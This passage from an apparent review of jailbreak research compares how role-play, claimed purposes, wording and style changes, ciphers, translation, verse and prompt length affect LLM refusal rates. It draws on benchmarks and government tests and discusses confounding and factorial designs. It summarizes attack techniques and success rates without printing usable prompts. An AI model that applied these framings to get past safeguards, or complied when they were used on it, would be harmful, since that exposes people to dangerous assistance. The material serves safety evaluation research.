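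The same experiment allows a rough comparison with role-play because it also tested PAIR, which according to Zeng and colleagues often ends up with prompts that use personas or imagined scenes. PAIR succeeded on 86% of requests on Gemma 3 and 67% on Phi-4, far more than the persuasive rewrites. But PAIR uses each refusal to revise its next prompt, and the persuasive rewrites were not revised this way, so its higher success rate may have little to do with role-play. None of these studies put the same requests into all four framings under the same conditions, so their results cannot be used to rank the framings.

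### Public collections and patched prompts

Giarrusso and colleagues call role-play one of the most used approaches and the basis of several well-known families of prompts. It is probably prominent in public collections largely because it is convenient. Writing a scene takes no special software. Jin and colleagues represent a jailbreak prompt as a scenario joined to a question, and a user can keep the scenario and change only the question. A persona can also last for a whole conversation. A persuasive argument, by contrast, usually has to fit the particular request, which is why Zeng and colleagues trained a model to write one each time.

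Researchers add to the imbalance by withholding prompts out of caution. Zeng and colleagues published their list of techniques but share the prompts only with researchers whose applications they have reviewed, and Shah and colleagues left their prompts out. Anyone could copy the prompts on Jailbreak Chat. A public collection therefore overrepresents prompts that are easy to reuse and share, and these may not be the most effective.

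Developers can read the same collections. Jin and colleagues say that handwritten jailbreaks often stop working soon after publication because developers patch the weakness, and Zeng and colleagues had already called handmade fictional templates easy to defend against. The August 2026 test by Pratap and colleagues partly supports this. Most of the models they tested refused every public prompt, but Granite 4.1 complied with more than half, so patching is not universal.

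Models can also refuse a known prompt more easily than they can resist its framing. Jin and colleagues used their program to rework the old prompts and reported success on 70.8% of questions with GPT-4o and 68.2% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These rates probably overstate how often the models gave harmful help, because a reply counted as a success if its similarity to the model's earlier refusal fell below a threshold, and an evasive or irrelevant answer could meet that test. People who rated a sample of replies did find them harmful, but the sample came from GPT-3.5.

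There is thus good evidence that some models have largely been patched against published role-play prompts. The evidence is much weaker for role-play in general, and none of these experiments tested newly written scenes on the leading models of late 2026. A tester can check whether the patch extends beyond published prompts by pairing each one with a new prompt that has the same characteristics in different words. If the model refuses the public prompt but complies with the new one, it has probably learned to recognise the public prompt's wording.

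### Claimed context and the GAO tests

A claimed purpose may be harder to patch than a persona, because an honest user and a dishonest one can type the same words. In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, covertly tested how Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok respond to a determined user (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a bomb and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid.

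The investigators triggered some safeguard in all four chatbots, such as a refusal or a suspended account. But in under 12 hours, each chatbot also gave information that GAO judged feasible for planning an attack. The investigators checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. According to the summary page of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months.

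GAO attributes the results to "common safeguard-bypassing techniques" but does not name them in its summary of the findings. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI and began with prepared prompts, which failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised follow-ups based on the answers. This does not show that claimed context made the difference, because investigators can pose as ordinary users without making false claims in their prompts. GAO's Kevin Walsh, quoted in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), said that the technology cannot yet work out the motive behind a question. That limitation could plausibly explain the results, but the tests did not isolate it.

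Four successes in four tests show that a persistent person could get past the safeguards on each of these products in the spring of 2026, but four tests are too few to estimate reliably how often this would happen. Even if the tests were independent and had the same chance of success, a true rate of 47% would still produce four successes about one time in twenty. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), investigators ran the experiment once per chatbot and did not disclose which product gave which result, so the tests cannot be used to rank the companies. All four companies say they have since improved their safeguards.

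The success rate also depends on whether it is counted by test or by response. The attacks succeeded in 100% of tests. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the exercise and found three (0.9%) that fell short of its current policy. The two figures also come from different judges. OpenAI graded single responses, while GAO asked whether the information as a whole would help someone plan an attack. To measure the effect of a claimed purpose, investigators would have to repeat the same requests with and without the claim, several times on each chatbot.

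## Wording, writing style, language and encoding

Testers can also change the wording of a request without adding a character, a story or an argument. Someone who wants the assistant's code word can ask for it in slang, technical vocabulary, verse, French or a cipher. A common explanation for why this can work is "mismatched generalization". *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso et al., 2026) uses the term for cases where a model understands a transformed request well enough to answer it but fails to apply its safety training. This is plausible because a model learns languages and styles from a huge amount of text but learns to refuse from far fewer examples. The result therefore depends on whether the model can read the new form and whether it has learned to refuse harmful requests in that form, and a success rate alone does not separate these two factors.

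### SORRY-Bench

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 hazard categories, and rewrites each one in 20 ways, adding 8,800 prompts. Six rewrites change the writing style (a question, slang, an uncommon dialect, technical terms, misspellings and role-play), and five add a form of persuasion. Four encode the request in ASCII, in Morse code, or with the Caesar or Atbash cipher, which replace letters by a fixed rule. The other five translate it into French, Chinese, Tamil, Marathi or Malayalam.

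The judge is a small language model that Xie and colleagues trained on human verdicts. It counts a response as compliance if the response contains substantial content that directly helps with the request. Everything else, even nonsense, counts as refusal. Compliance isn't always harmful, because the 44 categories include requests that some developers allow, such as one for help drafting a lease.

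Xie and colleagues tried all 20 rewrites on eight models, which newer ones have since replaced. The table gives the percentage of requests that six of the eight complied with. Each percentage is the model's rate on the unchanged requests plus the published change.

| Model | Unchanged | Question | Technical terms | Caesar cipher | Atbash cipher | Tamil | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
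| GPT-4o | 30 | 32 | 49 | 46 | 0 | 31 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 15 | 31 | 2 | 0 | 38 | 21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 34 | 45 | 2 | 0 | 69 | 43 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 | 17 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 74 | 26 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35 | 27 | 48 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 42 |
| Mistral 7B | 67 | 54 | 83 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 74 |

Technical terms raised compliance on all eight models, by 8 to 19 percentage points. The persuasive rewrites had the largest effect, up to 67 points. Questions lowered compliance on six models, but on three of those the drop was one point. With 440 requests, a change of less than about six points could easily be due to chance. The effects of the other styles depended on the model, as the effect of sentiment did in the COLD-Attack tests. Slang raised GPT-4o's compliance by 12 points and dialect raised it by 14, but each lowered Gemma's by four. Misspellings raised Gemma's compliance by 12 points and GPT-4o's by five.

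These results bear on the strong reading of the claim about attributes, that a score on one attribute is a poor guide to the others. Ranking the eight models by compliance gives nearly the same order for the unchanged requests and the technical versions, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones). Between the unchanged requests and the Tamil translations, the correlation is −0.60, so the models that looked safest in English tended to look worst in Tamil. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but a tester could still have predicted the technical results fairly well from the unchanged requests and would have been badly misled about Tamil.

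SORRY-Bench may become less useful as a test because its prompts are public. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) used the 440 original prompts and 8,800 rewrites to train a model that writes attacks, and then trained other models to resist it. A model trained to resist such attacks may do well on SORRY-Bench because its training included similar rewrites.

### Refusing a prompt and failing to read it

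Encoding reduced compliance to 5% or less on seven of the eight models. According to Xie and colleagues, most models could not decode the prompts and often answered with nonsense, which counted as refusal. On the eighth model, GPT-4o, compliance rose by 12 points with ASCII codes and 16 with the Caesar cipher, but fell by 20 with Morse code and to zero with Atbash.

A model's measured compliance rate on encoded prompts is the share it decodes multiplied by the share of those it complies with. Suppose a weak model decodes 5% of the prompts and complies with 80% of those, for a compliance rate of 4%. A stronger model that decodes 90% and complies with 20% of those has a rate of 18%, so it looks less safe even though it refuses a much larger share of the prompts it decodes. The weak model's low rate may also disappear when its successor can decode the cipher.

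A tester can check how well a model reads encoded prompts by sending harmless questions in the same encoding and counting the correct answers. The judge can also record unreadable responses separately instead of counting them as refusals.

Newer tests with the same benchmark have the same problem. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (November 2026) reported results for the 20 rewrites on 17 model configurations in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They point out that low compliance with encoded requests cannot establish refusal. Other rewrites clearly defeated refusal training. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests and with 91.5% under its most effective rewrite. For four small Qwen3 models, the highest compliance rates were 92.6% to 95.3%, and 97.9% to 99.1% when the models reasoned before answering. These highest rates are each model's worst result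 out of 20, so they don't describe its typical behaviour.

A lenient judge can make the opposite error. When Niloy and Rahaman tested seven small models, obfuscated prompts had the highest success rate of any type, 62.3%, if partly harmful responses counted as successes. The judge rated only 7.1% of the responses to these prompts as fully harmful. Encoding can therefore look like the strongest attack or one of the weakest, depending on how the judge classifies unclear answers.

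#### Translation

The effect of translating prompts into Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam also depends on how well a model understands these languages. Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat understood them poorly and complied less often than in English, by 20 to 58 points. GPT-3.5, Gemma and the two Llama 3 models understood them better and complied more often than in English, by 20 to 60 points. GPT-4o's compliance stayed within four points of its English rate.

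One interpretation is that models at first fail to understand a rare language, then understand it without reliably refusing in it, and eventually do both. The data fit this pattern, but they come from eight models at one time, not from one model as it improved. Chinese and French, which the models read better, changed compliance by at most 15 points. A test in French is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in Tamil, even though a table might list both as "multilingual".

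As with encodings, a judge has to check what the model answered, since some apparent successes in Nguyen and colleagues' tests were only translations of the request.

### Formatting phrases in benchmark requests

Even harmless words can affect whether a model complies. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) took 2,134 requests from seven benchmarks, including AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and separated the harmful subject of each from wording about the form of the answer, such as "create a list of". Of 36 models, 32 had a higher ASR with the full request than with the subject alone. The difference was largest in the Mistral family and smaller or reversed in the Llama and Gemma families.

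Xiao and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks overstate how often models comply with the harmful intent itself. But a prompt that only names something dangerous may not amount to a request, and the model can respond with a general description that the judge finds harmless. Part of the difference may therefore come from removing the request rather than its style. However, Xiao and colleagues found a similar effect when they added formatting phrases of their own.

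Their training experiment is better evidence that style matters. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that asked for a list or a poem. Afterward, each copy was much more likely to comply with harmful requests that asked for the same format. Adding a few refusal examples in that format largely prevented this, and worked better than adding examples in other styles. One would expect this if refusal learned in one style carries over only partly to another.

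### Triggering cues and Intent Laundering

Xiao and colleagues argue that benchmark wording makes attacks look too successful, but Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering* that it makes models look too safe. Their study is mainly about the datasets. Among the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench, they found many "triggering cues", which have an overtly harmful connotation and tend to set off a refusal by themselves. Some, such as "steal", are negative in almost any setting, while others, such as "without getting caught", signal bad intent only in context.

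Golchin and Wetter say that real attackers usually avoid words that would trigger a model's safeguards. This seems likely for skilled attackers, but the study includes no sample of real attacks to compare with the benchmarks.

#### Near-duplicate requests

The benchmarks also contain near-duplicate requests. Golchin and Wetter counted a request as a duplicate if its embedding similarity to at least one other request reached a threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were duplicates, and at 0.99 more than 11% were. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had fewer duplicates than AdvBench, with 16% at 0.85, against 3.5% in its GSM8K sample.

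The results at lower thresholds may exaggerate the problem because embedding similarity has weaknesses. The results at 0.95 and above are harder to dismiss. For their own tests, Golchin and Wetter merged AdvBench requests with a similarity above 0.9, which left 207.

Duplicates make a success rate less precise than it appears. If near-duplicates always get the same response, a rate measured on all 520 requests has a margin of error at least 1.6 times as wide as it would be for 520 distinct requests. For example, Guo and colleagues' 67% success rate for fluent continuations on Llama 2 would have a margin of more than six percentage points instead of four. Duplicates also give some subjects more weight than others, so the rate itself can be too high or too low.

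#### Removing the cues

Golchin and Wetter then had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests to remove the cues while keeping the intent and all relevant details. They sent the originals and the rewrites to ten models. The table shows the ASR for five of the models and the mean for all ten, with one rewrite per request.

| Model | AdvBench: original | AdvBench: cues removed | HarmBench: original | HarmBench: cues removed |
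|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9 | 82.6 | 11.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0 | 95.7 | 0.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4 | 79.7 | 8.5 | 70.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 17.9 | 90.8 | 36.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 81.2 | 0.5 | 89.0 |
| Mean of ten models | 3.86 | 87.54 | 10.55 | 79.10 |

The mean also rose from 3.54% to 88.06% on 288 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Golchin and Wetter had not used to develop the method. On HarmBench, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rates of the ten models with the original wording and the highest with the cues removed, so a tester who used only the original wording would have ranked these two safest.

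When Golchin and Wetter used GPT-5.1 to revise the failed rewrites, success rates reached 90% to 100% within a few rounds. These rates partly reflect the extra attempts, so they are less useful for judging the effect of the cues.

#### What caused the increase

Golchin and Wetter infer that refusals depend largely on the cues. But their experiment doesn't isolate the cues, because the rewrites also moved many requests from the real world into invented settings. An invented setting may raise compliance even when the cues are left in. Separating the two effects would require four versions of each request: the original and the neutral wording, each in both a real and an invented setting.

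Some independent evidence suggests that vocabulary matters. Sorokoletova and colleagues tested pairs of harmful requests, one in prose and one in verse, on a single model, Qwen3-14B. The outcomes changed when they moved the overtly harmful terms from the prose into the poems. Using moderately neutral terms instead had no consistent effect. The test included only 30 pairs, but it did not rely on a new setting.

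*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another type of conspicuous wording. A filter tended to block prompts that openly told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, but let through prompts resembling ordinary questions much more often. The attack methods also differed in other ways, so this association is weaker evidence about wording than a controlled comparison would be.

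The invented settings may also have made the answers less harmful than direct answers would have been, since advice about an imaginary world may be too vague to use in the real one. Golchin and Wetter therefore had GPT-5.1 rate each answer to a rewritten request twice, once for safety and once for practicality. The practicality scale has five levels, from "inapplicable" to "extremely applicable", and allows for reasonable adjustments to real conditions. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was in the top three levels of both scales.

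The practicality rating made almost no difference to the results, excluding on average less than 1% of the unsafe answers on AdvBench and about 2% on HarmBench. Either nearly all the answers were usable or the judge was too generous. Three human experts rated 100 responses, and the judge matched their majority verdict on practicality for 94. But pairs of experts agreed only 77% of the time on average, so the three were split on about 34 responses. Answers to the original requests received no practicality rating, so the study cannot show whether the invented settings made the answers less useful.

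GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers, so it may have been biased toward judging that its rewrites preserved the intent. However, its safety judgments matched the experts' majority on 90 of the 100 responses, and errors on that scale could not explain increases in ASR of nearly 70 points on HarmBench and more than 80 on AdvBench. The study is therefore strong evidence that a low ASR on the original requests does not show that a model will refuse the same intent in other words, but weaker evidence that the cues alone caused the refusals.

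### Requests in verse

Rewriting a request as verse changes its vocabulary, sentence structure and imagery at once. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), from Sapienza University of Rome and the research organisation DEXAI, tested poetic prompts on 25 models from nine companies. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each containing a harmful request. Most of the requests concerned cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Each model received each poem once, with no follow-up.

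On average, 62% of the responses were unsafe. Bisconti and colleagues give no success rate for prose versions of these 20 requests, so this figure does not measure the effect of verse. They compared prose with verse using 1,200 requests from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, which DeepSeek-R1 rewrote as verse. Across the 25 models, the ASR was 8.08% for prose and 43.07% for verse.

| Model | 20 handwritten poems | 1,200 requests in prose | The same requests in verse |
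|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 10.2 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 95 | 7.5 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3 Max | 90 | 2.9 | 55.4 |
| Grok 4 | 35 | 16.0 | 34.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.6 |

The effect of verse ranged from very large to slightly negative, despite the word "universal" in the paper's title. Qwen3 Max was much safer than Grok 4 in prose but much less safe in verse. Bisconti and colleagues report increases of up to 18 times, but that figure comes from Qwen3 Max, whose rate in prose was very low, so the difference in percentage points is a better measure.

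Among hazard categories, the effect was largest for privacy violations, where the ASR rose by 44.7 points, and smallest for sexual content, where it rose by 24.6 points.

Within the GPT-5 family, the smaller models complied less with verse. On the 20 poems, attack success rates were 10% for GPT-5, 5% for GPT-5 mini and 0% for GPT-5 nano, so only two poems separate the largest model from the smallest. The order was the same on the 1,200 verse prompts, with rates of 6.1%, 3.7% and 1.5%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may fail to work out what a metaphor refers to. If so, their low rates partly reflect a failure to understand the prompt, as with ciphers, and a more capable model with the same safety training could comply more often.

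Three language models judged the responses by majority vote. One, DeepSeek-R1, had also written the verse prompts and was among the models tested. The judges could mark an answer unsafe for going along with a harmful request even if it contained no usable instructions, so the reported rates of unsafe answers may include answers of little practical value. People checked 600 responses, about 1% of the total, and mostly agreed with the judges. Bisconti and colleagues call their rates a likely lower bound, but they note that judges of this kind tend to overcount unsafe answers, which would make the rates too high.

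#### Why verse might work

Sorokoletova and colleagues, from the same group, looked for the feature of verse that raises the attack success rate (ASR). On Qwen3-14B, the ASR was 10.44% for prose requests and 46.92% for verse. They then added or removed one poetic device at a time in 30 pairs of requests. No single device was necessary or sufficient for an attack to succeed, and adding or removing one changed the outcome about 16% of the time on average.

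Sorokoletova and colleagues' results for rhyme show why the effects of a poem's parts are hard to separate. Adding rhyme to prose turned seven of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but in all seven cases the rhyme had forced a change of vocabulary, and the researchers attribute the result to the missing harmful words. Removing rhyme from poems turned five of 30 unsafe answers toward refusal. The poems were also 3.3 times as long as the prose on average, so the two differ in length as well as style.

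The model's internal processing distinguished verse from prose: a simple classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly from how the model distributed its attention across the prompt. The same information was much less useful for predicting whether a particular poem would produce an unsafe answer. These findings come from a single mid-sized model, and the larger models that Bisconti and colleagues tested may process verse differently.

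#### Later tests of literary styles

The closest follow-ups that test many models use other literary forms. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (January 2026) reported that requests hidden in stories succeeded 71.3% of the time on 26 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 33%, compared with 10% on the handwritten poems. OpenAI's models ranged from 35% to 57%, although its smaller ones had rates of no more than 10% on the poems. A model that resists verse may therefore be much less resistant to another literary form.

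*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026) tested 31 models with AILuminate requests rewritten in five styles, including bureaucratic language, archaic theology and stream of consciousness. The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time, and the rewritten ones between 36.8% and 64.7%, depending on the style. The rewritten requests succeeded least often against Anthropic's models, at 16.7%, compared with about 42% for OpenAI's and more than 65% for those of several other companies.

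These tests don't isolate the effect of style either, because each prompt in the stories test and the April benchmark also asks the model to analyse a text. Galisai and colleagues intended that task to compete with the model's training to refuse, so a model might comply because of the unfamiliar language, the task or both. Neither follow-up used verse, so the best evidence on verse still comes from models released in 2025 or earlier.

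## Prompt length and the problem of attributes that occur together

Like verse, a persona, a story or an argument tends to make a prompt longer. If two attributes usually occur together, a tester who compares success rates for one may be measuring the effect of the other. Length is a good attribute for studying this problem because a program can measure it exactly and a tester can change it without changing the request.

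### What length can mean

Researchers usually measure length in tokens, but a prompt can reach 2,000 tokens in several ways. It may contain many instructions that compete with the model's training to refuse. It may contain many example questions and answers, setting a pattern that the model continues. Or it may contain a lot of background text, so that the request is a small part of the prompt and far from the developer's instructions. Length itself could also matter if a model learned to refuse mainly from short prompts.

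### Prompts collected online

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, on Discord, on websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreak prompts, mostly because users had tagged them as such. The jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the average for the others. Their length increased over the year, with peaks in the three months when OpenAI released versions of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards.

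These figures describe what people wrote in 2023 and don't show that length helped. Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into families by similarity of wording, and the average length of the 11 largest families ranged from 328 to 1,122 tokens. Prompts in the "Basic" family, which average 426 tokens, mainly give ChatGPT a character who ignores the rules. Those in the "Advanced" family, which average 934 tokens, add deception, orders to answer and claims of special access. If the "Advanced" prompts worked better, the reason could be either the extra tactics or the extra words.

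The same doubt applies to a correlation in *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), which found that longer jailbreak prompts were significantly more successful on ChatGPT. Long and short prompts tend to come from different methods, so comparing prompts by length across a mixture of methods largely compares the methods themselves. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) found that several methods that start from handwritten jailbreaks averaged more than 300 tokens per prompt. GCG and COLD-Attack, which add a passage of fixed length, produced the shortest prompts among the methods that use feedback from the model.

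### Adding text to a fixed request

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 keep the request the same and vary the amount of text around it. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts that put a long series of example questions and answers before the request. The prompts filled up to 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples, so the number of examples could be varied separately from the number of tokens. On Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, the attack success rate (ASR) followed the number of tokens more closely than the number of examples. Harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones, and even meaningless filler worked.

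The ASR did not always rise with prompt length. When the prompt opened with a malicious instruction, the ASR peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and then rose again near the maximum length. A tester who compared only the first peak with the dip after it would have concluded that extra text makes models safer. When the opening instruction was harmless, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to the maximum length, so the effect of length depended on what else was in the prompt.

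*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) also reports that harmless text lowers refusal, in this case text on the same theme as the request. The attack succeeded much more often when the request came at the beginning of the text than at the end, so a test of length has to keep the request in the same place.

Other models react in the opposite direction. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave harmful tasks to agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) and padded the tasks with up to 200,000 tokens. When random tokens followed the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but by half according to its results section. By that point Grok could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so fewer refusals did not mean more harm.

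Distance from the developer's instructions may explain part of the effect. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), the researchers inserted text from old books between a protective system prompt and a jailbreak prompt. The protection weakened as the inserted text grew, until the model resisted the jailbreak less than it did with the same padding and no protective prompt. Defences that adjusted the model's internal state at every token remained effective.

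The most informative design varies both length and another attribute in the same experiment. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, wrote each of 100 AdvBench requests in four forms. One stated the request outright, and the other three split it into incomplete pieces that the model had to combine. They tested every form with no extra text and with 16,000 and 64,000 tokens of text from books. The table gives the percentage of safe responses at the shortest and longest settings for five of their 15 models, with the three split forms averaged.

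| Model | Stated: no extra text | Stated: 64,000 tokens | Split: no extra text | Split: 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 52 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100 | 98 | 91 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 55 | 27 | 6 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 100 | 100 | 44 | 60 |
| Mean of 15 models | 100 | 95 | 55 | 42 |

The extra text lowered safety by an average of 5 points when the prompt stated the request and 13 when the model had to infer it. Gemini 3 Flash accounts for more than half of the 5-point drop. A tester who used only stated requests would have found that length hardly matters for most models and missed a large effect on GPT-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three of the 15 models, including Qwen3-Next, were safer on split requests when the text was longer.

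Some responses may have been safe only because the model failed to find the request. Fu and colleagues checked this on a smaller model, GPT-oss-20b, using harmless requests in the same forms. The model combined the pieces correctly at least 95% of the time at every length, but at 64,000 tokens it handled only 75% of the requests that the text stated outright. Its 99% safety score for stated harmful requests at that length may therefore overstate how often it refused.

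### When one attribute stands in for another

Confounding occurs when a second factor that differs between groups distorts a comparison of them. Suppose long jailbreak prompts succeed 50% of the time and short ones 10%, whatever their framing. A tester has 100 role-play prompts, 80 of them long, and 100 plain prompts, 20 of them long.

| Framing | Long prompts: successes | Short prompts: successes | Overall success rate |
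|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 40 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 42% |
| Plain | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 18% |

Role-play prompts succeed 24 percentage points more often than prompts with the other framing, entirely because a larger share of them are long. Role-play has no effect of its own, since long prompts succeed half the time and short ones a tenth of the time under either framing.

Whether the tester should correct for length depends on what the tester wants to know. To find out if role-play itself weakens refusal, the tester has to compare prompts of equal length. But setting a scene takes space, and if role-play is what makes these prompts long, people who switch to it really do succeed more often. The 24 points would then be a fair estimate of their gain, and correcting for length would hide it.

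### Matched pairs and factorial designs

In a matched-pair test, both prompts in a pair contain the same seed request and differ in one attribute. The tester counts the pairs in which only one prompt succeeds and records which version it was. This removes differences between requests, but it assumes that the edit changes only that attribute, which is hard to achieve. Deleting a persona also shortens the prompt, and replacing it with filler of the same length may have its own effect, as Kim and colleagues' meaningless text did. The result also holds only for prompts like those in the pairs, so an effect measured in short prompts may be different in long ones.

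A factorial design can detect such differences because it tests every combination of the attributes. Testing role-play and length would require four versions of each request, with a long and a short version both with and without role-play. Every attribute then occurs equally often with and without each of the others, so the effect of one can't be mistaken for the effect of another. The tester has to be able to write every combination, though, and it may be impossible to fit a full role-play scene into ten words. The number of versions also doubles with each added two-setting attribute, so ten such attributes would require 1,024 versions of every request.

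Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, used this design to study the parts of role-play prompts separately. They wrote four role-play prompts, each with a persona, a scenario around the request, and closing instructions about the task and the answer. They tested all eight combinations of the three parts on 457 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The differences are as published and can be off by 0.1 because of rounding.

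| Other parts of the prompt | Without persona | With persona | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 17.7 | 3.7 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 50.5 | 31.2 |
| Closing instructions | 26.4 | 50.9 | 24.5 |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8 | 80.2 | 14.4 |

Testers would have thought the persona almost irrelevant if they added it to a bare request, but very powerful if they added it to a scenario. The four differences average about 18 points, which describes none of the four cases well. Language models judged the answers and people did not check a representative sample, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

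Length may still be a confounder, because each part makes the prompt longer and none of the eight combinations replaces a part with neutral text. The persona adds the same words every time, so a fixed effect per added word cannot explain why its contribution ranges from 4 to 31 points, but a sharp rise in risk beyond a certain total length could.

In the same paper, refusal fell from 41–99% for bare requests to 0–10% for complete role-play prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. But this comparison is confounded, because for three of the four models the bare requests came with a short system prompt and the role-play prompts did not. Chowdhury and colleagues point this out, and they kept the system prompt policy the same throughout the eight-way test.

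### Regression and causal models

Someone who analyses an existing collection of prompts can't choose the combinations, but can adjust for the attributes statistically. A common method is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of success p from an equation such as

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁R + b₂L,

where R is 1 for role-play and 0 otherwise, and L is 1 for long prompts and 0 for short ones. In the invented example, b₀ is −2.2, b₂ is 2.2 and b₁ is zero, so the regression correctly finds that role-play adds nothing once length is in the equation.

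It would not have done so if the tester had not recorded length, because regression can correct only for measured attributes. Regression also needs both long and short prompts of each framing. If every role-play prompt were long and every plain one short, no calculation could separate the effects of role-play and length. The equation must also have the right form. This one assumes that role-play multiplies the odds of success by the same factor at every length. If role-play worked only in long prompts, the equation would need another term, b₃RL.

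A causal model also represents which attributes influence which others. Researchers draw it as a graph with an arrow for each direct influence. For example, the graph can show role-play affecting success both directly and by making the prompt longer. Researchers can choose the arrows from prior knowledge or have a program infer them from the data. Such programs commonly assume that no unmeasured attribute influences two of the measured ones, which is a strong assumption because prompts vary in so many ways.

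#### A causal study of 37 prompt features

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, applied this approach to 35,000 jailbreak attempts. They combined 100 templates with 50 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to seven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and three sizes of Qwen. They recorded 37 features of each prompt, using rules to measure some, such as template length, and GPT-4o to label others, such as a commanding tone. After ruling out 64% of the possible arrows in a causal graph, they used a language model and a neural network to learn the graph from the features and the types of response.

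The most frequent direct causes of harmful answers in the graph included the type of encryption, a persona with idealised traits, the number of task steps and the amount of background information. The paper's text also lists scrambled letter order, but this is not among the leading causes in its table. Template length isn't in the top five either, although in one example path it affects the answer through the tone of the prompt. Extra steps and background both lengthen a prompt, so length may matter mainly because of this added content.

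There are good reasons to treat these only as candidate causes. Most of the features belong to the template, so the data contain only about 100 independent examples of them, not 35,000. The five leading causes of harmful answers are also the five leading causes of answers with warnings, and four of them reappear for refusals. The list therefore identifies features that affect how a model responds, but not necessarily features that make it comply. The choice of program also affected the number of arrows. On the same data, two standard methods drew 174 and 381, while the new one drew 213.

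Pan and colleagues also shuffled the data to break the link between prompts and responses, and the number of arrows fell to 78. This indicates that the graph reflects real associations, but shuffling would also remove associations produced by confounding.

An intervention is a better test. They trained a model to rewrite prompts to strengthen the supposed causes, then compared the attack success rate (ASR) before and after rewriting, using both their own prompts and StrongREJECT.

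| Model | Own prompts: before | Own prompts: after | StrongREJECT: before | StrongREJECT: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 23.7 | 28.0 | 6.7 | 12.8 |
| Baichuan2 | 35.6 | 38.8 | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| GLM4 | 34.9 | 38.1 | 10.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3 | 14.3 | 15.1 | 1.7 | 3.6 |

The rates rose on all four models, which supports the idea that the features matter as a group. The evidence is weakest for Llama 3. Even if each of its rates on the first set came from 5,000 independent prompts, chance would produce a gap that large about 30% of the time. Because the rewriting could change several features at once, the results do not confirm any particular feature as a cause.

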